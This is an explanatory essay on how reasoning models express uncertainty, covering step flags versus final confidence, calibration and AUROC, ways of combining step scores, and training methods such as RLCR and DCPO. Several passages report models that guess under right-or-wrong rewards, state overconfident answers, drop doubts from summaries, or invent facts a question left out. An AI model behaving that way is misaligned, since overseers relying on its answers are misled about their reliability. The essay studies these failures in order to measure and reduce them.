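# Expressing uncertainty during long reasoning versus only at the final answer

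## What is the difference between doubting a step and doubting the answer?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it answers. Some of that working is wrong, so an overseer, who may be a person or another system, has to decide whether to rely on the result. The model can help by expressing doubt about the answer as a whole, either by giving a probability that it is right (a final confidence) or by declining to answer (an abstention). It can also express doubt about one step, meaning a single inference or calculation that a reader could judge right or wrong.

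Suppose a model writes a twenty-step proof. Step 12 is a lemma, a smaller result that the rest of the proof uses, which says that an inequality holds for every whole number n. The model's argument for the lemma works when n is even but is vague when n is odd. The other nineteen steps are sound. The lemma may well be true, but the model hasn't proved it for odd n.

Suppose the model ends with "I am 58% sure". That is enough confidence to spend an afternoon on an idea, but far too little for a theorem that other people will build on. The figure also doesn't show which steps are doubtful. It could come from one weak lemma and nineteen nearly certain steps, or from twenty steps that are each slightly shaky. In either case, an overseer who wants to be certain has to reread all twenty.

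A model that says only "I cannot solve this" avoids giving a false proof, but it also withholds the nineteen sound steps along with the weak one. The overseer cannot tell whether the model had no idea or was missing one lemma, and a colleague who could have settled the odd case in ten minutes never hears about it.

If a model writes "Step 12 may fail when n is odd" in a twenty-step proof, the overseer knows which step to check, but not how likely it is to fail or whether the proof could be repaired if it does. The absence of doubts about the other nineteen steps is reassuring only if the model usually flags the steps it gets wrong.

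Mathematicians sometimes say both how sure they are of a result and which part of the proof they doubt. In *liquid tensor experiment* (2020), Peter Scholze challenged others to check one of his theorems by computer. He wrote that being 99.9% sure was not enough, because people would use the theorem as a black box and a mistake in its proof could go uncaught. He called the reduction of the theorem to a narrower statement very safe. He had "small lingering doubts" about the argument for that narrower statement, and he thought nobody else had dared to examine the argument's details.

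### What the model writes and what the reader sees

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model's output as a trace of n reasoning steps, T = (s₁, …, sₙ), followed by a final response R. The twenty-step proof is part of R. The trace that precedes it may be several hundred sentences long and full of false starts and repeated calculations.

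Long traces are less orderly than the notation implies. They lack clear step boundaries, as Gani and colleagues point out, and a second run on the same problem may divide the work differently. This makes "step 12" much harder to find in a trace than in a numbered proof. Some steps also matter far more than others.

Doubt makes up a fair share of a model's reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) sorted the sentences in mathematical reasoning traces into eight types. Computation was the most common, at 32.7%. Sentences expressing confusion, re-evaluation or backtracking made up 14.0%, twenty times the share that stated the final answer.

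Most readers never see those sentences. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. A different model writes a summary, and the newest Claude models return no thinking text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and includes a summary only when a developer asks for one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". Full traces come mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

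A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out doubts. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, searched the output of seven models for hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "not sure". They found none in 35.4% of the summaries from three commercial models, compared with 17.7% of the full traces from four open models. They attribute the difference to compression, which is plausible, but the two groups contain different models. The commercial models also varied widely, with no hedges in 53.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries but only 0.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Whatever the cause, an overseer who relies on a model's doubts should want them in the delivered text.

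### Four kinds of doubt in the middle

Researchers use "uncertainty during reasoning" for at least four things. The examples below all come from the imagined proof.

| Kind of doubt | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation that the model later resolves | "Wait, does this hold for n = 0? Yes, both sides equal 1." | The model's own check, a moment later |
| Forecast of whether the attempt will succeed | "I give this approach a 40% chance of reaching a proof." | Whether the attempt ends in a correct proof |
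| Doubt about one inference | "The inequality in step 12 may not follow when n is odd." | Whether that inference is valid |
| Unresolved doubt in the delivered text | "The theorem holds if Lemma 12 does; I have not proved the odd case." | Whether the proof still has a gap there |

A doubt can move from one row to another. The worry about odd n starts as a doubt about an inference. If the model then finds an argument, the worry was a hesitation. If it finds none and writes that in the proof, the worry becomes an unresolved doubt. If it neither resolves nor reports the worry, the overseer receives a proof that looks complete but has a gap.

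Hesitant wording in a reasoning trace is a poor guide to whether the model is still undecided about its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a trace where the model has settled on its answer, then counts the sentences before and after it that open with words such as "wait", "but" or "check". The distributions were largely similar on both sides of that point across three models and three sets of mathematics and science questions.

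Forecasts can also go wrong because the plan changes. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked web-searching agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. One question concerned a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then tried the Nobel Prize, then combined the clues, and its confidence fell from 70 to 55. The combined search led to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rose to 95. The early ratings were reasonable for the searches the agent later abandoned, but they did little to predict how the task would end.

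Doubt about one step can disagree with a forecast of whether the final answer is right. A model may correctly flag a badly argued lemma in step 12 of a proof, yet the lemma may be true and the theorem may hold. Or the flag may be mistaken while an error in step 17 ruins the proof. This distinction matters when interpreting results on trained markers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a special marker wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right, and the training did not check the marked steps, so the marker looks like a flag on a step but partly serves as a forecast of the final answer's correctness.

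Unresolved doubts are harder to count, because someone has to check that nothing later in the text resolved them. As a rough substitute, Pandey and colleagues divide the number of hedging expressions by one plus the number of checking expressions ("let me check", "substitute back"). Six hedges give a ratio of 6 with no checks and 1 with five checks. A higher ratio is meant to indicate more unresolved doubt. But the ratio counts checks whether or not they address the doubt, so checking step 3 lowers it even if the model's doubt was about step 12.

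Findings about "uncertainty" can look contradictory because researchers measure different kinds of it. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models voiced doubt in 25–85% of responses, depending on the model and test, and that this doubt had only a weak or negative link to a correct answer. They counted any expression of doubt, ambiguity or confusion, so a doubt the model resolved in the next line counted the same as one about a gap it never filled. They did not separately measure doubts about particular inferences, so their finding is not evidence against flagging those.

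### How to score a doubt

A model's final confidence in its proofs is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the proofs are correct. For example, about 58% of the proofs it rates at 58% should be correct, so calibration can't be judged from a single proof.

Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to everything and is right 60% of the time. On the ten proofs, that model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for choosing among them because every proof gets 0.6, whether it is right or wrong.

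AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With six correct proofs and four incorrect ones, there are 24 such pairs. If every proof receives a confidence of 0.6, all 24 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

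Now suppose the model rates five proofs at 0.8, and four of them are right, while it rates the other five at 0.4, and two of them are right. These ratings are also calibrated. There are 24 ways to pair a right proof with a wrong one. The right proof has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10, and the lower score in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Halving every confidence would break the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on the ranking.

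An AUROC of 0.71 is ordinary for current models. Yona and colleagues report that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given required discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above. These figures concern recall of facts, so they may not apply to proofs.

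Judging step flags requires other measures, precision and recall. The ten proofs have 200 steps in total. Suppose each of the four wrong proofs contains one bad step, and the model flags six steps, three of them bad. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are bad, here 3 out of 6, or 50%. Recall is the share of bad steps that are flagged, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. An overseer who follows the flags reads six steps instead of 200 and finds three of the four errors. Both numbers are necessary because a model that flags all 200 steps has 100% recall but only 2% precision. Accuracy would be misleading, since a model that flags nothing classifies 98% of the steps correctly but finds no errors.

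Guo and colleagues report a precision of about 80% and a recall of 88% for the trained marker, but they define both by the final answer. Precision is the share of triggered responses that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong responses that are triggered. A wrong response with its error in step 12 and the marker at step 3 still counts as a success. The figures are good evidence that the marker detects wrong answers, but they don't measure how often it finds the faulty step.

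All four measures compare doubt with the truth. Gani and colleagues instead compare it with the model's internal confidence, which they estimate from the model's internal states, its word probabilities or repeated sampling. They score a step as 1 − |D − C|, where D is how decisive the wording is and C is the estimated confidence. A step with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7. A false lemma still scores close to 1 if the model states it flatly and with high internal confidence.

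### What the overseer has to decide

An overseer must decide whether to rely on the answer, where to look for errors, and whether to intervene before the model finishes.

Whether to rely on the answer depends on whether the whole proof is right, which is what a final confidence estimates. If relying on a correct proof gains one unit and relying on a false one loses L units, relying on the proof is worthwhile when L is less than p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the proof is right. At 58%, the loss from a false proof can be at most about 1.4 times the gain from a correct one. This calculation needs calibrated probabilities, but choosing the safest few out of many proofs needs only a good ranking.

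A single score for a whole proof cannot show which step to check. Guo and colleagues make this point about trajectories in general, which often have one unreliable step among reliable ones. The value of flagging a step depends on how long it takes to check. Low precision is a serious problem if an expert needs a day for each step, but recall matters far more if an automatic checker needs only seconds.

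Correcting step 12 early can avoid having to redo steps 13 to 20, which may all depend on it. Guo and colleagues favour the marker for early intervention because it appears before the model has committed to an answer. In long web searches, however, Li and colleagues found that letting an agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested had a mean AUROC above 0.60, while the agents' confidence at the last step reached 0.85. Differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Guo and colleagues trained their marker and used fairly short factual questions, while Li and colleagues only prompted for a confidence, on tasks where the agents kept changing direction. A proof could resemble either case, depending on whether the model would have gone back to the odd values of n without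 help.

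## How do doubts about steps add up to doubt about the answer?

A proof is right only if all of its steps are. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that every step is right is the product of the separate chances:

P(all steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of twenty steps has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. A model can therefore be nearly sure of every step and still have about a one in three chance of a mistake somewhere.

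If the steps may not be independent, their probabilities give only a range for the chance that all of them are right. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, derive both ends of this range for a method that splits "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims and rates each one. The chance that all steps are right is at least 1 minus the sum of their error chances (or 0, if the sum is more than 1), because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed that sum. It is at most the probability of the step least likely to be right. For twenty steps at 0.98, the range runs from 0.60 to 0.98.

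Suppose there are 100 proofs of twenty steps each, and each step fails in two of them, for a total of 40 errors. If no proof contains more than one error, 60 proofs are error-free. If all twenty steps fail in the same two proofs, 98 are error-free. If the steps fail independently, about 67 are. The range widens as proofs get longer, and at fifty steps it runs from 0 to 98.

Step probabilities can be multiplied even when the steps are not independent, as long as each probability assumes that all earlier steps are right. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 is, times the chance that step 3 is right given that steps 1 and 2 are, and so on, is exactly the chance that every step is right. Multiplying by 98% for step 12 is therefore correct if that figure assumes that steps 1 to 11 are right. If the figure also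 includes the risk that step 12 inherits an earlier mistake, multiplying counts that risk twice.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, may come close to the chain rule because of how people label their training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) define the score of a whole solution as the product of its step scores. They note that the labels usually stop at the first error. Such labels cover a step only when every earlier step was right, as the chain rule requires.

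### The same total from different doubts

A final confidence of 58% in a twenty-step proof could come from very different levels of confidence in the steps. Every step might have a 0.973 chance of being right, since 0.973²⁰ is about 0.58. Or one step might have a 0.70 chance and the other nineteen a 0.99 chance each, since 0.70 × 0.99¹⁹ is also about 0.58.

Suppose an expert has time to check one step. Confirming the weak lemma raises the probability that the proof is correct from 0.58 to about 0.83. Confirming any one step of the uniform proof raises it only to about 0.59, and the expert would have to confirm thirteen steps to reach 0.83. The lemma has a 30% chance of being wrong, and finding that out early is also useful. If the weak-lemma proof contains an error, there is a 71% chance that the lemma is wrong. The corresponding figure for any given step of the uniform proof is about 6%.

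Concentrated doubt also makes the total less sensitive to the independence assumption. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.70 for the weak-lemma proof and from 0.46 to 0.97 for the uniform one.

Step probabilities distinguish the two proofs only if the model can identify the weak step, and in some arguments nobody can find the false step.

### Why step probabilities do not fix the total

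An overseer who has only a probability for each step cannot work out the probability that the answer is right.

Errors tend to cluster. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to rate each step of its solutions and found that errors were often not independent, because wrong solutions frequently contained several. One misread definition can spoil steps 4, 9 and 15 together, and the product of the steps' probabilities is then too low. If all twenty steps of a proof depend on one reading of a definition, which has a 2% chance of being wrong, and are otherwise certain, the proof has a 98% chance of being right, not the 67% obtained by multiplying twenty steps at 98% each.

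The product can also be far too high. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defends multiplying probabilities as a default when nothing is known about how two events are related, but shows that this can fail badly. A random whole number up to N is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of consecutive primes, or some 5,200 below a million. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Nothing in the calculation indicated this connection, and a product of 0.67 for a proof likewise doesn't include the chance that someone will later notice a connection between its steps.

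Multiplying the steps' chances of being sound can understate confidence in the answer when some steps are redundant. Suppose a proof gives two separate arguments for the same lemma, each with a 0.80 chance of being sound. Multiplying gives 0.64, but the lemma is proved if either argument is sound, which has a 0.96 chance if the arguments fail independently. Automatic breakdowns often have a milder form of this problem, with claims that partly repeat each other. When King and colleagues asked AI judges to compare pairs of claims under the same parent, between 3% and 23% of the pairs failed a test for overlap or contradiction, depending on the model, the task and the judge.

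The answer can also be right when a step is wrong. Two slips in a long calculation may cancel, or a badly argued lemma may be true anyway. The full formula therefore has a second term:

P(answer right) = P(right | no wrong step) × P(no wrong step) + P(right | some wrong step) × P(some wrong step)

Suppose a proof has a 0.58 chance of having no wrong step, and a quarter of flawed attempts still reach the right answer. The chance that the answer is right is then 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.42, or about 0.69. An overseer who needs only the answer can use 0.69, but one who needs a valid proof should use 0.58.

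The second term matters most in a reasoning trace, where the model can catch a wrong step and replace it. If one step in the trace is known to be wrong, the product is 0, no matter how good the final answer is. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring the trace and rating only the steps of the delivered solution.

Finally, the first factor in the formula is not always 1 either, because the listed steps can all be right and still be incomplete. A proof that handles even n correctly but never mentions odd n has no wrong step, yet it doesn't prove the theorem. King and colleagues tested for this by asking whether the smaller claims together established the larger one. On software tasks, claims written by GPT-5.6 Sol passed 92–99% of these checks, depending on the judge, and claims written by the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B passed 67–82%.

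### Product, minimum and last step

Systems that score steps usually have to combine the scores into one number, to rank solutions or to decide which ones a person should read. Three rules for doing this are common. The table applies them to the two proofs above, assuming that each score refers only to its own step and that the weak lemma is somewhere in the middle.

| Rule | Uniform proof | Weak-lemma proof | What the rule assumes |
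|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.58 | 0.58 | Errors in different steps are independent |
| Minimum | 0.97 | 0.70 | Other steps fail only when the weakest step fails too |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.99 | The last score already accounts for every earlier step |

Multiplying the confidence in each step penalises longer arguments, which is reasonable if they have more places to go wrong. But the penalty is arbitrary when the number of steps depends on how finely the model divides its work. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation* illustrates this risk.

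The system in *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) multiplies the confidences of the steps in a chain, whose length varies, and sends any result whose product falls below a fixed threshold to a human reviewer. With a threshold of 0.80, ten steps at 0.98 would pass (0.82) and twelve would not (0.78), even if the twelve were the same argument written out more fully. Splitting a step in two leaves the product unchanged only if the model gives the halves higher confidences that multiply to that of the original step.

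The minimum has the opposite fault, because it gives twenty steps at 0.98 the same score as two hundred. The chance that every step is right can't be higher than the minimum, whether or not the steps are independent, so the minimum tends to be overconfident. In King and colleagues' comparison on office-software tasks, the average gap between confidence and success rate was 0.28 for the minimum and 0.13 for the product, although the minimum was slightly better at ranking successes above failures.

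The choice of rule also affects which steps a model learns to doubt. Wu and colleagues rewarded their model according to whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine its step confidences into one number during training. Suppose the model gives 80% to each of ten steps in a wrong solution. The product is 11%, which is a sensible confidence for a wrong answer, so training does little to change the step confidences, even though 80% is too high for the wrong step and no step stands out. With the minimum, the combined confidence can be 11% only if some step is rated at 11%, so training pushes the model to give a low confidence to the step most likely to be wrong.

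The results fit this account. On a hundred very hard competition problems, the model trained with the minimum was better at separating right steps from wrong ones than the model trained with the product (AUROC 0.79 against 0.74), but slightly worse on whole answers (0.86 against 0.88). The step figures depend on GPT-5's judgment of which steps were right.

Using only the last step's score makes sense when that score concerns the whole task, as it did for the web-searching agents that Li and colleagues studied. King and colleagues tested a narrower score, the probability that a second model assigned to the words of an agent's final action. How fluent that action is gives only weak evidence about whether the agent made a mistake thirty actions earlier. The score's AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.61 on three sets of tasks, often no better than guessing.

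A final score that predicts correctness well may not help locate the error. Wu and colleagues also tested a value network, a component used in training that estimates after every word whether the final answer will be right. Its last estimate had an AUROC of 0.88, but its estimates fell when the model ran into a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it. An overseer who looked for the error where confidence dropped would start reading past the mistake.

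### Doubting one's own checking

If doubts about steps multiply, doubts about checking those steps might multiply too. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that they do, and that no belief would survive if people followed reason alone.

Hume began with long calculations. Nobody is certain of the total in a merchant's long account, he argued, yet the account is only a series of additions of two numbers. If each addition were certain, the total would be too, so even a single addition must fall short of certainty. This argument uses the product rule in reverse, inferring doubt about the additions from doubt about the total.

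Hume then considered the reliability of the person checking. A mathematician who knows that she sometimes makes mistakes should estimate how reliable she is. That estimate may also be wrong, so she should allow for errors in it, then for errors in that allowance, and so on without end. Hume held that each new doubt weakens her belief, even when the estimate is favourable, until the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence". He didn't expect anyone to lose all belief this way. Because people go on believing, he concluded that belief must rest on something besides reasoning.

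The main reply to Hume's argument is that a favourable check should raise confidence. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, traces this reply to Thomas Reid and distinguishes two situations that Hume's argument conflates. A bet on four races that pays only if all four horses win becomes less likely to pay with every race added, because every horse must win. A second witness to an event usually makes it more likely that the event happened, even if that witness is not very reliable. Rechecking a proof looks more like hearing a second witness. Hume himself observed that a mathematician's confidence grows each time he goes over a proof, and again when his friends approve it.

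Suppose a checker passes every right proof and 40% of wrong ones. If a proof with a 58% chance of being right passes, the chance that it is right rises to 0.58/(0.58 + 0.40 × 0.42), or about 78%. A useless checker, which passes right and wrong proofs equally often, leaves the chance at 58%.

Anyone who scores reasoning traces can make Hume's mistake by treating a check as one more step. If a trace has twenty steps, each rated 0.98, their product is 0.67. Multiplying in five successful checks, each rated 0.95, lowers the score to 0.52, so the model would lose credit for checking its work.

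Even when doubts lower confidence, they do not have to lower it to zero. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, point out that multiplying the probabilities leaves out the chance that a belief is true even if the judgment supporting it is false. In their example, a person gives a sum a 0.9 chance of being right if their assessment of their own reliability is correct, and 0.5 if it is not. If they fully trust the assessment, their confidence in the sum is 0.9. If they give the assessment itself a 0.9 chance of being correct, their confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.86. Another round of doubt lowers it to 0.844, but no number of rounds lowers it below 5/6, about 0.83.

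Millican's own objection is that reason doesn't require the later rounds. Someone who solves equations correctly 95% of the time has good reason to use that figure when deciding whether to insure against a mistake. If records show that their past estimates of their own accuracy were three points too high, they should cut the figure to 92%, though the solution they favour stays the same. Another round would require a record of how accurate their earlier corrections were, which hardly anyone has.

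## How do models express doubt at the final answer, and why do they often fail to?

A model can decline to answer by writing "I don't know", by pointing out that the question lacks a necessary fact, or by reporting "no solution found" on a research problem. What its training rewarded largely determines whether it declines when it should and how accurate its stated confidence is when it does answer.

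### When declining is worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and declining earns 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − L(1 − p) on average. That is more than 0 only if

p > L/(1 + L)

If a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0, the model should submit a proof only when its chance of being right is above L/(L + 1). That threshold is 50% when L is 1, 80% when L is 4 and 90% when L is 9. A proof with a 58% chance of being right earns 0.16 points on average when L is 1, so the model should submit it. When L is 4, the same proof loses 1.10 points on average, so the model should decline. An overseer deciding whether to rely on a proof uses the same rule.

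If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold for answering is 0, and a model with even a 1% chance of being right does better by answering than by declining. Many reasoning models are trained with such a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. Deducting a point for every response except the right answer wouldn't help, because "I don't know" would lose the point too.

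Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess in an exam that has no penalty for mistakes. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, which rates conversations on a scale, gave partial credit. A model that guesses therefore ranks higher than one with the same knowledge that declines to answer when unsure.

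Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice test earns 0.25 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Developers also train models on some tests, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, so the incentive to guess affects the model itself as well as its leaderboard rank.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold and the penalty into each question. Without a stated threshold, no single model can be best, because how cautious a model should be depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer questions from a company's documents, instead sets L at 4 and withholds this value from the products to measure how cautious they are by default.

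A model may have its own confidence threshold for answering even if nobody gives it one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to decline once its confidence fell below about 39%. That would be the right threshold if a mistake lost only 0.63 points. The model also followed instructed thresholds imperfectly. When the instructed threshold rose by 10 percentage points, the model's confidence had to rise by about 15 percentage points for it to remain equally willing to answer.

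Training a model to obey a stated confidence threshold has proved difficult. Wu and colleagues drew a random threshold for each training problem, told the model the threshold, and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The model hardly changed its behaviour in response. It declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where declining can gain nothing, and it still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 100%. They had more success when the model stated its confidence and the reader chose the threshold.

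### Rewarding an accurate percentage

A model will state an honest confidence only if honesty earns the best reward. A scoring rule for probabilities is called proper if, on average, nobody can improve their score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built such a rule into a training method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

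R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in weather forecasting and elsewhere.

Take a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns for different stated confidences.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward at a 30% chance |
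|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

The average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the model's probability of being correct and q is the confidence it states. The average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence equals p, and any misstatement lowers it by the square of the difference. If the model has a 30% chance of being correct, the highest average reward is 0.09.

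The model still gains nothing by declining, because p² is above 0 whenever the answer has any chance of being right. It also gains nothing by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right but easier to judge accurately, since p² grows with p. But the reader now sees "30%" next to the answer. A reader who loses 4 points by relying on a mistake needs 80% and will ignore the answer, while a mathematician looking for ideas may find it worth an hour of work.

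Wu and colleagues derive a natural interpretation of squared error using a hypothetical reader with threshold t, who scores a right answer at 1, a wrong one at −1 and no answer at 2t − 1. This reader prefers an answer to none exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t. A model that states a confidence of q in effect answers every reader whose threshold is below q and declines for the rest. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, a right answer scores 2q − q² and a wrong one scores −q². These are the RLCR rewards, so RLCR in effect trains the model to serve readers with every threshold.

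Not every proper scoring rule would work. For a stated confidence q, the logarithmic score adds ln q to the reward if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% confidence earns 0.30 − 0.61, or −0.31, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns more, at 0. Damani and colleagues prove that squared error avoids this problem, because its penalty is small enough that trying to be right always earns more on average than answering wrongly on purpose.

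RLCR was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, using questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Some of the necessary paragraphs were deleted so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with ordinary training. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69, while the ordinary model's was 0.50, no better than guessing. On mathematics, accuracy was also similar (72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% without), and the gap was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

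The benefit was smaller on subjects outside the training data. Across six other question sets, the gap was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with ordinary training. The gap was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, so rewarding only right answers had widened it. Even after RLCR, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence, but the analysis accounts for little of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues removed the analysis, the gap rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they added it to the ordinary model, which wasn't trained to state its confidence accurately, the gap fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

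### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy and training for calibration work against each other. Their version of RLCR solved 32.8% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 40.0% for ordinary training.

Ma and colleagues' explanation starts from a model that is already overconfident. Training for accuracy makes successful attempts more likely. If those attempts also tend to carry higher confidence, this training raises the model's average confidence, which needs to fall. Ma and colleagues prove that under these conditions the accuracy and calibration objectives push the model in opposing directions. This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues that the best possible model under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated, because the conflict arises in the training steps towards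 that model.

Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer only for being right, and separately rewards the stated confidence for being close to a target. The target combines the result of that attempt with the model's success rate over a group of attempts at the same problem. The success rate matters because DCPO measures closeness by absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule for a single right-or-wrong result. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0 gives an expected error of 0.30, while stating the honest 0.3 gives 0.42. DCPO solved 41.6% of the AIME problems, and its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for RLCR.

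However, the evidence for a general conflict is weak. AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so the 7.2-point loss amounts to about two problems per run. Across Ma and colleagues' five mathematics tests, RLCR averaged 56.5%, only 0.9 points below ordinary training with a stated confidence (57.4%). DCPO averaged 60.8%, which is a more convincing advantage.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later compared the methods on the same base model and found no loss of accuracy. Average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was 64.2% with ordinary training, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports small differences in both directions. RLCR scored higher on medical diagnosis (55% against 50%) but two points lower on coding and on factual questions. Wu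 and colleagues' model, trained with an equivalent reward, solved 39.5% of a hundred very hard problems, compared with 36.1% for ordinary training. Calibration training may reduce accuracy in some set-ups, but not in all.

Wang and colleagues find that models use very few confidence values, which is a more persistent problem. Before calibration training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so if a model gives 30% confidence once in a thousand attempts, training has almost no chance to reinforce that value when it is right. After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

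To fix this, they first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample fifty responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30% of attempts succeed, a right response gets 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value. Starting RLCR from this trained model reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%.

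### Doubtful reasoning, definite answers

Stating a confidence level helps when a question has a definite answer that the model may have gotten wrong. If a question has no definite answer, the model should say so. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered unless the model knows the dog's weight.

That example comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), whose *AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A question may lack necessary facts, have an unclear purpose, rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion, concern recent events or have no known answer. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed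 out what was missing. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

None of the 20 models tested did well on every set of questions. Scores ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger versions of the same model were hardly better than smaller ones.

To isolate the effect of training a model to reason, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics and science, their strongest subjects. They often invented facts that the problem left out. With more room to reason, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), s1.1 became more accurate on answerable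 problems but abstained no better on one set of unanswerable problems and worse on another.

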